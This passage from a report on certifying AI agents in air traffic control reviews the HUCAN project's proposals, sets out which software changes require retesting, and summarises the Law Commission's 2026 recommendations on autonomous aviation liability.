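HUCAN, a SESAR project on certifying highly automated systems, examined whether existing approaches can support arguments like this one. Its first results appear in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, who assessed new approaches to certification against nine criteria, including safety, accountability and human factors.

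Traditional safety methods look for components that fail, but an AI agent can contribute to an accident when nothing has broken, for example if it and the controller each expect the other to stop a climb. Lanzi and colleagues say that the fault trees used for aircraft systems cannot properly represent human performance or such interactions. They also found a "human gap" in certification approaches, which treat matters such as trust and accountability as general principles rather than concrete requirements.

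Developers also know more about an AI system's limits than the regulators and providers who have to judge it. The safety case above has the same problem, since its writers usually want approval. A provider could reduce the problem by giving the regulator the failed runs as well as the successful ones, and by paying an independent team to look for traffic that makes the agent fail.

Lanzi and colleagues propose three directions:

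- use the level of automation to decide how demanding certification should be, and assess the system in phases as it matures
- replace general guidance on human factors with standards that regulators can enforce
- widen certification to cover accountability, public oversight and environmental protection

The second is the most useful for human oversight. A regulator could, for example, require a minimum detection rate and specify how to measure it. The first is less well supported, because the researchers found it unclear how to classify some functions, including decision support, when they applied levels of automation to four planned systems. The third could improve public trust, but a wider process could take longer and distract from safety.

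They also argue that certification should depend on a system's risks and its use at a particular location, not on the technique behind it. A rule-based agent and a neural network that did the same job would then have to meet the same requirements. These proposals suggest directions for a certification method, but a provider could not yet follow them as one.

### Which changes need a new test?

Keane and colleagues note that current certification cannot accommodate an agent that learns in use. Developers can still retrain an agent offline and release a new version, but each release is another change to the functional system and needs an assessment. How much testing must be repeated depends on what changed.

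| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording or layout of the agent's suggestions | A team trial, because controllers may read them differently |
| One rule, or a small correction to the software | A comparison of the old and new versions in simulation, then MBT if the agent's clearances differ |
| A retrained neural network | MBT, real-sector simulations, a shadow trial and a team trial |
| New data sources or flight-path predictions | Real-sector simulations and a shadow trial |
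| A new sector, or new boundaries | Real-sector simulations, a shadow trial and training for controllers |
| More traffic or more authority | A team trial under the new conditions |

Developers can easily run the old and new versions in simulation on thousands of recorded situations and list every clearance that differs, so instructors only need to review those. This isn't enough for a retrained network, because its behaviour may also have changed in situations the recordings don't include. Editing rules can also have wide effects. Hawk's developers revised its logic between its two tests, and its results changed in three of the four competencies.

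An improvement can also make an agent harder to supervise. If controllers have learned that an agent stops climbs below crossing traffic, a new version that turns aircraft instead may surprise them, even if both solutions are safe. The provider should tell controllers what has changed and let them practise with the new version before it enters service.

Frequent retesting uses up hidden exercises. The college has 12 versions of its assessment, which would last only four tests if each used three. Keane and colleagues describe using language models to generate traffic scenarios from written requests, which could supply more exercises. Controllers would have to check the complicated scenarios, because software cannot easily confirm that they match the request.

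### The Law Commission and liability

A safety case may show that a provider acted responsibly, but it doesn't settle who is liable after an accident. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends changes to the law, has been reviewing autonomous flight. The review includes air traffic management, which was left for a second consultation (Law Commission, 2024). One aim was to make sure the law can attribute criminal and civil liability when something goes wrong (Law Commission, 2026).

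The Law Commission published its final report on 20 May 2026, according to its *Aviation autonomy* page, and the government now has to consider it. The key recommendations include reallocating the pilot's responsibilities when an aircraft is fully autonomous and changing the law so that providers can offer traffic management to drones. The Commission also recommends updating hijacking law to cover people who seize an aircraft remotely. New Law Journal's *Law Commission launches recommendations on drones* (2026) adds that no specific law stops one pilot from controlling several aircraft, which creates legal uncertainty.

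None of these recommendations covers who is responsible for an AI agent that instructs airliners. Under the same principle, the law could specify who takes over each of the controller's responsibilities when software makes the decision. Until it does, a provider will have to rely on existing law and its contracts with developers.

Product liability, which makes producers responsible for harm from defective products, may be especially difficult to apply. The Law Commission accepts in its *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026) that the law may need more work for aircraft that rely on AI. An air traffic agent raises a similar problem. If its developer promised no more than one unsafe suggestion in 10,000 and the agent met that rate, a court would have to decide whether an unsafe suggestion that led to an accident was a defect or a risk that the provider had knowingly accepted. The contract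 should therefore state the expected error rate and who pays for the harm, although it cannot remove anyone's criminal liability or stop injured passengers from suing.
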